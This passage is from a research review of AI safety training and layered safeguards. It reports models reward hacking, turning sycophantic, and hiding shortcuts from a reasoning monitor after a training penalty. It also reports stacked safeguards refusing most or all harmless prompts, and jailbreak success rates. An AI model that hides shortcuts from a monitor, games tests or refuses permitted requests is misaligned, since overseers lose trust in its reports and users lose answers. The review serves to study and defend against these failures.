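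Jailbreak resistance, by contrast, followed the same pattern whatever the pretraining. When Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from 0% to 60%, attack success fell sharply at first and changed little once the share passed 5%. Further training on harmless chemistry examples then raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

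### How easily later training overrides an earlier stage

A small amount of later data can cancel the effect of a much larger earlier training stage. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a fictional shipping charter, a set of rules for assigning crews fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

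Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. In a model trained on documents about maximising profit, the same share of contrary examples cut the choice of the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. The earlier training largely determined the outcome when the later data left the choice open, but lost most of its influence when a few later examples contradicted it.

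After the conflicting examples, the charter-trained model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking a model about its rules could miss the change. In a Gemma model, charter training raised charter-following by 34 points over a control when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most conditions had one training run, though the sensitivity to conflicting examples appeared in three models and at several amounts of charter training.

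### How consistency training can strengthen a fault

Consistency training teaches a model to produce consistent outputs, such as the same answer to different versions of a question. Because the model supplies its own training answers, the method needs few or no human labels, but its result depends unusually heavily on the model's existing behaviour.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 models they had deliberately trained to have one of four faults. The faults were reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task), emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on narrow harmful advice), sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer) and reliance on spurious correlations. They used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and ran 602 experiments.

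The table shows the share of all runs in which the fault became less common, and the average change in percentage points for two of the methods. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same answer to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it gave to a neutral prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) does the same with the model's activations.

| Fault | Runs that reduced it | BCT | ACT |
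|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

BCT teaches a model to stay honest under pressure if it already answers neutral prompts honestly, but spreads sycophancy to more prompts if its neutral answers are sycophantic. Africa and Mani use this difference to explain why earlier work found that consistency training reduced sycophancy. That work started with ordinary aligned models, whose answers to neutral prompts were usually sound.

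Methods that filter answers by agreement can have a similar effect, by strengthening whichever behaviour is already more common. Suppose a model answers each question twice, independently, and training keeps only the questions on which both answers are sycophantic or both are honest. If 70% of the model's answers are sycophantic, both are sycophantic 49% of the time and both are honest 9% of the time, so 84% of the retained answers are sycophantic. If 30% of its answers are sycophantic, 16% of the retained answers are.

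The effect of consistency training on sycophancy depended heavily on earlier tuning. In Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, it raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points when Africa and Mani had built the faulty model from the base version, but changed it by an average of only −0.2 points when they had started from the Instruct version. They credit RLHF with the protection, but the Instruct models had gone through full post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The 70B models also had only one run per condition.

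Africa and Mani first expected the results to be explained by selection, meaning training on the highest-scoring of several answers to each prompt. They prove that selection makes misalignment more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, and less common if they are less likely to be. In most of their experiments, though, the scores had little relation to misalignment, and training on a single unselected answer per prompt often worked as well as selection.

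In a control experiment, training each model on its own most likely answers, with no selection or revision, lowered reward hacking by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7. Selecting the answers in which the model was most confident raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its drafts raised it by 7.8. Reward hacking therefore seems to fall largely because training on self-generated text changes the model's output, while sycophancy grows when a method selects or revises answers.

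The paper suggests that reward hacking is brittle and sycophancy is stable, because answers from an 8B and a 70B model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But a difference between two models doesn't show how stable either model's behaviour is when the prompt changes. The paper also gives conflicting averages for some effects, such as −27.7 and −21.5 points for one method on reward hacking, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their exact size.

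### Inoculation prompting after alignment pretraining

Some earlier training stages don't change how much a later stage helps. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to training prompts whose answers contain that behaviour (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025, *Inoculation Prompting*). For example, if the training data contains code that cheats on tests, the prompt asks for code that cheats. This reduces the pressure on the model to learn cheating as a general habit, so it is less likely to cheat when nobody asks. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that the request has to describe the behaviour, because a similarly worded placebo didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

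*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a test on two alignment-pretrained models and an ordinary one, all with 6.9 billion parameters. A strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in all three. At each of three prompt strengths, the effect on the alignment-pretrained models was within 3 percentage points of the effect on the ordinary model.

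That conclusion comes from an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero, so a small study can easily find "no significant difference" when a real one exists. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference at least as large as a chosen margin. The version used here, two one-sided tests (TOST), has to reject both a difference of +3 points or more and a difference of −3 points or less. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −3 and +3.

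A margin of 3 points is wide for an effect of this size. Strong inoculation lowered misalignment by only about 6 to 7 points, so the test alone could miss a loss of more than 40% of the effect. The reported confidence intervals are more informative. They range from 5.3% to 9.0% before inoculation and from 0.1% to 0.7% after it, so inoculation removed at least 87% of the misalignment in every model. But rates of 0.1% and 0.7% differ by almost 2 in log-odds, more than half of the total shift of about 3.4, so inoculation could have been considerably weaker on one of the models without the test detecting it.

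Alignment pretraining also did little to prevent emergent misalignment by itself, since all three models had similar rates without inoculation. Tice and colleagues had found the same. The two methods therefore weren't removing the same failures, and inoculation had about as much left to fix in each model. A more demanding test would combine two methods that each lower the same measure.

Inoculation can also leave misalignment that appears only with certain prompts. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), it lowered misaligned answers from 11% to 2% without a system prompt, but the rate rose to 13% with some other prompts. Moving inoculation to an earlier stage doesn't fully solve this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that, after later training on risky advice, earlier inoculation reduced misalignment from 49% to 21% on similar questions and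 from 41% to 17% on others.

Consistency training may remove some of the misalignment that remains after inoculation. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares three instruct models' answers without a system prompt and with the inoculation prompt restored. Gautam and Shah (2026), in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, report that BCT reduced the remaining misalignment. BCT trains a model to repeat its answers to neutral prompts under other prompts. Inoculation has already made those answers mostly safe, so BCT spreads safe behaviour. BCT made the deliberately sycophantic models worse because their answers to neutral prompts were already sycophantic.

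## Deciding whether to add another safety layer

A developer deciding whether to add another safeguard to a tuned model needs to know how many more harmful answers it would stop and how many harmless requests it would block. Testing each layer separately isn't enough, because layers often miss the same harmful requests.

### When layers miss the same requests

A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful requests that it fails to stop. Suppose two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ check every request, and a harmful one gets through only if both miss it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that gets through as

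joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. If each layer misses 10%, the pair misses 1% when the misses are independent (ρ = 0) and 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. Adding the second layer therefore removes 90% of the remaining failures if misses are independent, but only 45% with a correlation of 0.5.

Two safety layers' misses can be correlated even when neither layer affects the other. Suppose 20% of harmful requests are hard to recognise, and each layer misses a random half of those but catches the rest. Each layer then misses 10% of harmful requests. Together they miss 5%, because a quarter of the hard requests get past both, whereas they would miss only 1% if their misses were uncorrelated.

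Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found almost exactly this pattern in checks on AI agents. The test set had 1,119 proposed actions, such as deleting a database, and 560 of them should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. If their misses had been independent, both judges would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. The second judge caught 89.5% of all harmful actions but only 51% of those the first had missed.

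A layer of 174 hand-written text patterns missed 13.4% of harmful actions, more than the model judges did, but it worked better as a second layer alongside a judge. It caught 88% of the harmful actions that one of the judges missed, about the same as its 87% catch rate overall. Judges from different companies shared misses about as much as judges from the same company. This suggests that a developer gains more from adding a different kind of check than from adding a second model to do the same job.

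The pattern-matching layer has serious weaknesses, though. It missed 53% of harmful actions in a set involving cloud services and similar systems, which its default rules don't cover. Those misses happened without anyone trying to evade the rules, and an attacker who knew them could craft actions to avoid them. On another team's dataset, the layer's misses were only about halfway between fully shared with the judges and independent of them. Yang concludes that the tests on the main data detected no correlation between rules and judges but didn't establish independence.

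A layer's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it adds. When Yang gave the pattern layer extra rules for cloud systems, the layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a human as misses), but the new rules caught nothing that a set of three judges had let through.

### The price of a guard

Whether a guard is worth adding depends heavily on how many failures the model leaves for it to catch. In an invented example, a service receives a million requests, 1% of them harmful. The guard wrongly blocks 5% of the 990,000 harmless requests, so users lose 49,500 answers the model would have given.

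| Harmful requests the model lets through | Guard's catch rate on those | Harmful answers stopped | Wrong blocks per harmful answer stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (5,000) | 90% | 4,500 | 11 |
| 2% (200) | 90% | 180 | 275 |
| 2% (200) | 50% | 100 | 495 |

The guard costs more per harmful answer stopped on the safer model mostly because that model gives fewer harmful answers to begin with. This alone makes the cost 25 times as high, and the guard's lower catch rate multiplies it by another 1.8.

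The fall in the guard's catch rate from 90% to 50% is an assumption, based on the idea that safety training removes the easy failures first, so the requests that still succeed are unusually hard to recognise. In the earlier example, where a fifth of harmful requests are hard, a guard catches 90% of all harmful requests but only half of the hard ones. If a tuned model fails only on hard requests, the guard catches 50% of what remains. For a model that misses 2% of harmful requests and a guard that misses 10%, a correlation of only 0.19 between their misses is enough to produce this fall.

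The results for Yang's judges support the assumption, but those for the pattern layer count against it, so a developer should measure the guard's catch rate directly. This should be done by running the guard on harmful answers collected from the tuned model, instead of relying on its score on a general benchmark. If the model fails on 2% of harmful prompts, the developer needs about 5,000 prompts to collect 100 failures. Even then, a measured catch rate of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 60%.

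The share of requests that are harmful also matters. If it were 10% instead of 1%, the guard in the last row would wrongly block 45 requests for each harmful answer it stopped. A guard that isn't worth adding to a general chatbot could be reasonable for a service that attracts more abuse.

### What happens when the layers run together

Measuring how often safety layers miss the same requests doesn't fully predict how they will perform together, because one layer may rewrite a prompt or change the model's answer. Later layers then receive different text than they did in separate tests.

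Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older chat model with weak safety training. The safeguards included a guard, a prompt encouraging refusal and classifiers that read the model's activations. Without any of them, adversarial prompts produced harmful answers 74% of the time. The guard alone cut this to 3.0%, and all seven together cut it to 2.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

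The other six layers therefore had almost nothing left to remove, but they greatly increased over-refusal. Without safeguards, Vicuna left 8% of harmless prompts unanswered. This rose to 26% with the guard and 83% with all seven layers. When the layers were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. Another 23 went unanswered only when the layers ran together.

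With the guard left out, the other six layers had more room to help. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time against all six together, compared with 65% against the best one alone. The expected rate, based on the separate tests, was 47%, so combining the layers achieved less than half of the expected improvement. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did better than its stronger member alone.

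In a repeat of the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which has more safety training than the first model, attacks succeeded on only about 15 of 100 harmful requests without safeguards. The full stack of safeguards stopped every attack, but it also refused every harmless prompt. Both models are old and small, and different thresholds would give different rates, so these figures don't predict what a current system would do. But they show why a developer has to test the assembled system both for harmful requests it answers and for harmless ones it refuses.

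How much a layer adds also depends on the attack. The guard let through 3% of attacks by the first method but 19% by another. Developers who tested the other layers against only the first method would have underestimated how many attacks the guard left for those layers to catch.

### Which combinations added up

*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to choose which combinations of defences to test. The researchers compared 28 individual and combined defences on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images and text. They also asked the 13-billion-parameter version to classify requests as ones to refuse or answer, and measured how each defence changed the probability of refusal.

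Safety prompts and safety training mostly made models more likely to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. Methods that rewrote the request, for example by adding a description of the image or an analysis of the user's intention, tended to widen the gap in refusals between the two kinds of request. Adding random noise to the text or image did little to increase refusals or widen the gap.

The table gives results for the smaller model on two benchmarks. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful requests the model handled safely, followed by the percentage of harmless ones it answered. The harmless requests in MOSSBench look more suspicious than those in the other benchmark.

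| Defence | MM-SafetyBench | MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 / 98 | 14 / 97 |
| Responsibility prompt | 12 / 96 | 32 / 96 |
| Example answers in the prompt | 15 / 97 | 37 / 95 |
| Supervised safety training | 20 / 95 | 50 / 88 |
| Intention analysis | 7 / 98 | 20 / 99 |
| Both prompts | 18 / 95 | 40 / 94 |
| Example answers + safety training | 60 / 90 | 65 / 77 |
| Intention analysis + responsibility prompt | 36 / 97 | 51 / 86 |
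| Intention analysis + safety training | 28 / 97 | 43 / 78 |

Combining the two prompts raised safety by only 3 points over the better prompt alone. Example answers and safety training worked much better together, although both mainly make the model more cautious. On MM-SafetyBench, the examples raised safety by 9 points in the original model and 40 in the trained one. The shift in log-odds also grew from 1.0 to 1.8, so the earlier training made the examples more effective. On MOSSBench, however, the shift fell from 1.3 to 0.6.

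The prompt also made the trained models less willing to answer harmless requests than it made the originals. On MOSSBench, adding the examples lowered the share of harmless requests that were answered, by 2 points in the original small model and 11 points in the trained one. In the larger model, the drops were 4 and 18 points. A developer who tested the prompt only on the original model would have underestimated this effect.

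Long and colleagues recommend pairing a method that makes a model more cautious with one that helps it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Combining intention analysis with the responsibility prompt fits that advice on MM-SafetyBench, where safety rose by 30 points and the model answered nearly as many harmless requests as before. On MOSSBench, however, the combination did about as well as safety training alone, and adding intention analysis to the safety-trained model reduced both safety and the share of harmless requests answered. Knowing how each method works separately is therefore not enough to predict how they will work together.

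These models handled few harmful requests safely at first, so they had far more room to improve than a well-tuned model would. Long and colleagues also excluded external guards, so their results are most useful for choosing combinations of prompts and training.

### Training that weakens a monitor

Some layers watch for bad behaviour instead of blocking it, such as a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating on a task. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could monitor a stronger reasoning model this way, and that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than reading only actions and outputs.

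Developers can also use such a monitor in training, by penalising the model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. OpenAI found that this could produce more capable and better aligned models when the optimisation was light. However, training may reward the model for mentioning cheating less as well as for cheating less, since either can avoid the penalty.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that went wrong when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, reproduced in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

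Counting only the suspicious terms would have shown a large improvement, but solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves increased by the same proportion, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning shortcuts could have caught at most 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the drop. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

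Training a model on a monitor's verdicts can make the monitor more likely to miss the failures that remain. A developer who wants an independent check should keep at least one monitor out of training and compare its findings with evidence that monitor doesn't use, such as whether the finished code solves the task.

### Rules for accepting or dropping a layer

Before adding a layer, a developer should measure harmful-prompt refusal (H), benign refusal (B) and attack success on the whole current system. Reporting results separately by topic and kind of attack is more useful than reporting one average, because a system with an excellent overall score may still fail often on a particular topic or attack. The remaining failures determine how much a new layer can help and which kind is worth trying.

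The new layer then needs testing on that same system, with and without it. A good result on a base model or last year's version is not a substitute. For instance, adding Llama Guard 3 to Arabic models coincided with higher H before extra refusal training, but usually with lower H after it.

Meta applied a similar principle to individual training examples when it developed Llama 2 in 2023. Its researchers placed a safety instruction before a prompt and collected the model's new answer. They then trained the model to give that answer without the instruction, but only if a reward model scored it higher than the original. The same rule could help later rounds of safety training avoid replacing good answers with worse ones, although errors in the reward model would affect which answers the developers kept.

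Existing layers need the same scrutiny, and removing them one at a time shows what each contributes. If two layers catch exactly the same requests, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both could be dangerous. A developer should remove one, then test the system again before deciding about the other.

Every such test should report both H and B, and the developer should decide beforehand what counts as a stop. One of Yang's judges often referred an action to a human instead of blocking it. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as stops and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure is appropriate only if a person will review the referred actions.

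Any change to the model, its prompts, its safeguards or the order of its training steps calls for another test. Models supplied by another company can also change without the developer doing anything. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus for 112 batches of actions, but another version answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, only the record of which model had responded revealed the switch.

A new version may reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In Yang's main tests, a Claude Sonnet judge missed 95 of 560 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 4 of 379 harmless ones. An older version missed 21 but wrongly flagged 76. The two tests delivered the actions differently, which may account for some of the gap. Someone who checked only the misses would have preferred the older version and overlooked its additional false alarms.

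### When a redundant layer is worth keeping

A layer with a small average gain may still be worthwhile if the failures it prevents are severe. In the guard example, the guard makes 495 wrong blocks for each harmful answer it stops. That is probably a bad trade if the harmful answer is an insult, but it could be a good one if the answer would help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

Narrowing the guard can greatly reduce the number of harmless requests it blocks for each harmful answer it stops. Suppose all 100 of the harmful answers it stops concern one dangerous subject, and 2% of harmless requests also concern that subject. A guard that works only on that subject would wrongly block 990 harmless requests instead of 49,500, or about 10 for each harmful answer stopped.

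*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) argues that catastrophic risks call for several layers because no single method is reliable enough. If each of ten methods fails 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, nine of them add no protection and the risk stays at 10%.

Dung and Mai compare seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might cause failure, including deceptive models, sudden jumps in ability and unexpected generalisation from training. Human feedback, AI feedback and training a stronger model on a weaker one's judgements share almost all of their weaknesses. Debate between models and steering of internal representations share fewer, so Dung and Mai consider them a promising combination. Their analysis is theoretical and tentative, and they don't estimate how often these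 failures would happen, but it gives a reason to doubt that another round of feedback training would be a good backup for the previous one.

The best layer to add may be less accurate than the alternatives. Suppose the current layer misses 10% of harmful requests. If a second layer also misses 10%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first layer's, 5.5% of harmful requests get past both. If the second layer instead misses 30%, but independently of the first, only 3% do. The less accurate layer could still be ruled out if it blocks too many harmless requests.

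Ordinary tests are unlikely to show the value of a layer meant for rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests will almost always miss it, so a useful layer and a useless one will usually get the same result. A more informative test is to switch off the other layers in a controlled setting and present the kind of failure this layer is supposed to catch. If it misses most of those cases, the severity of the risk doesn't justify keeping it.
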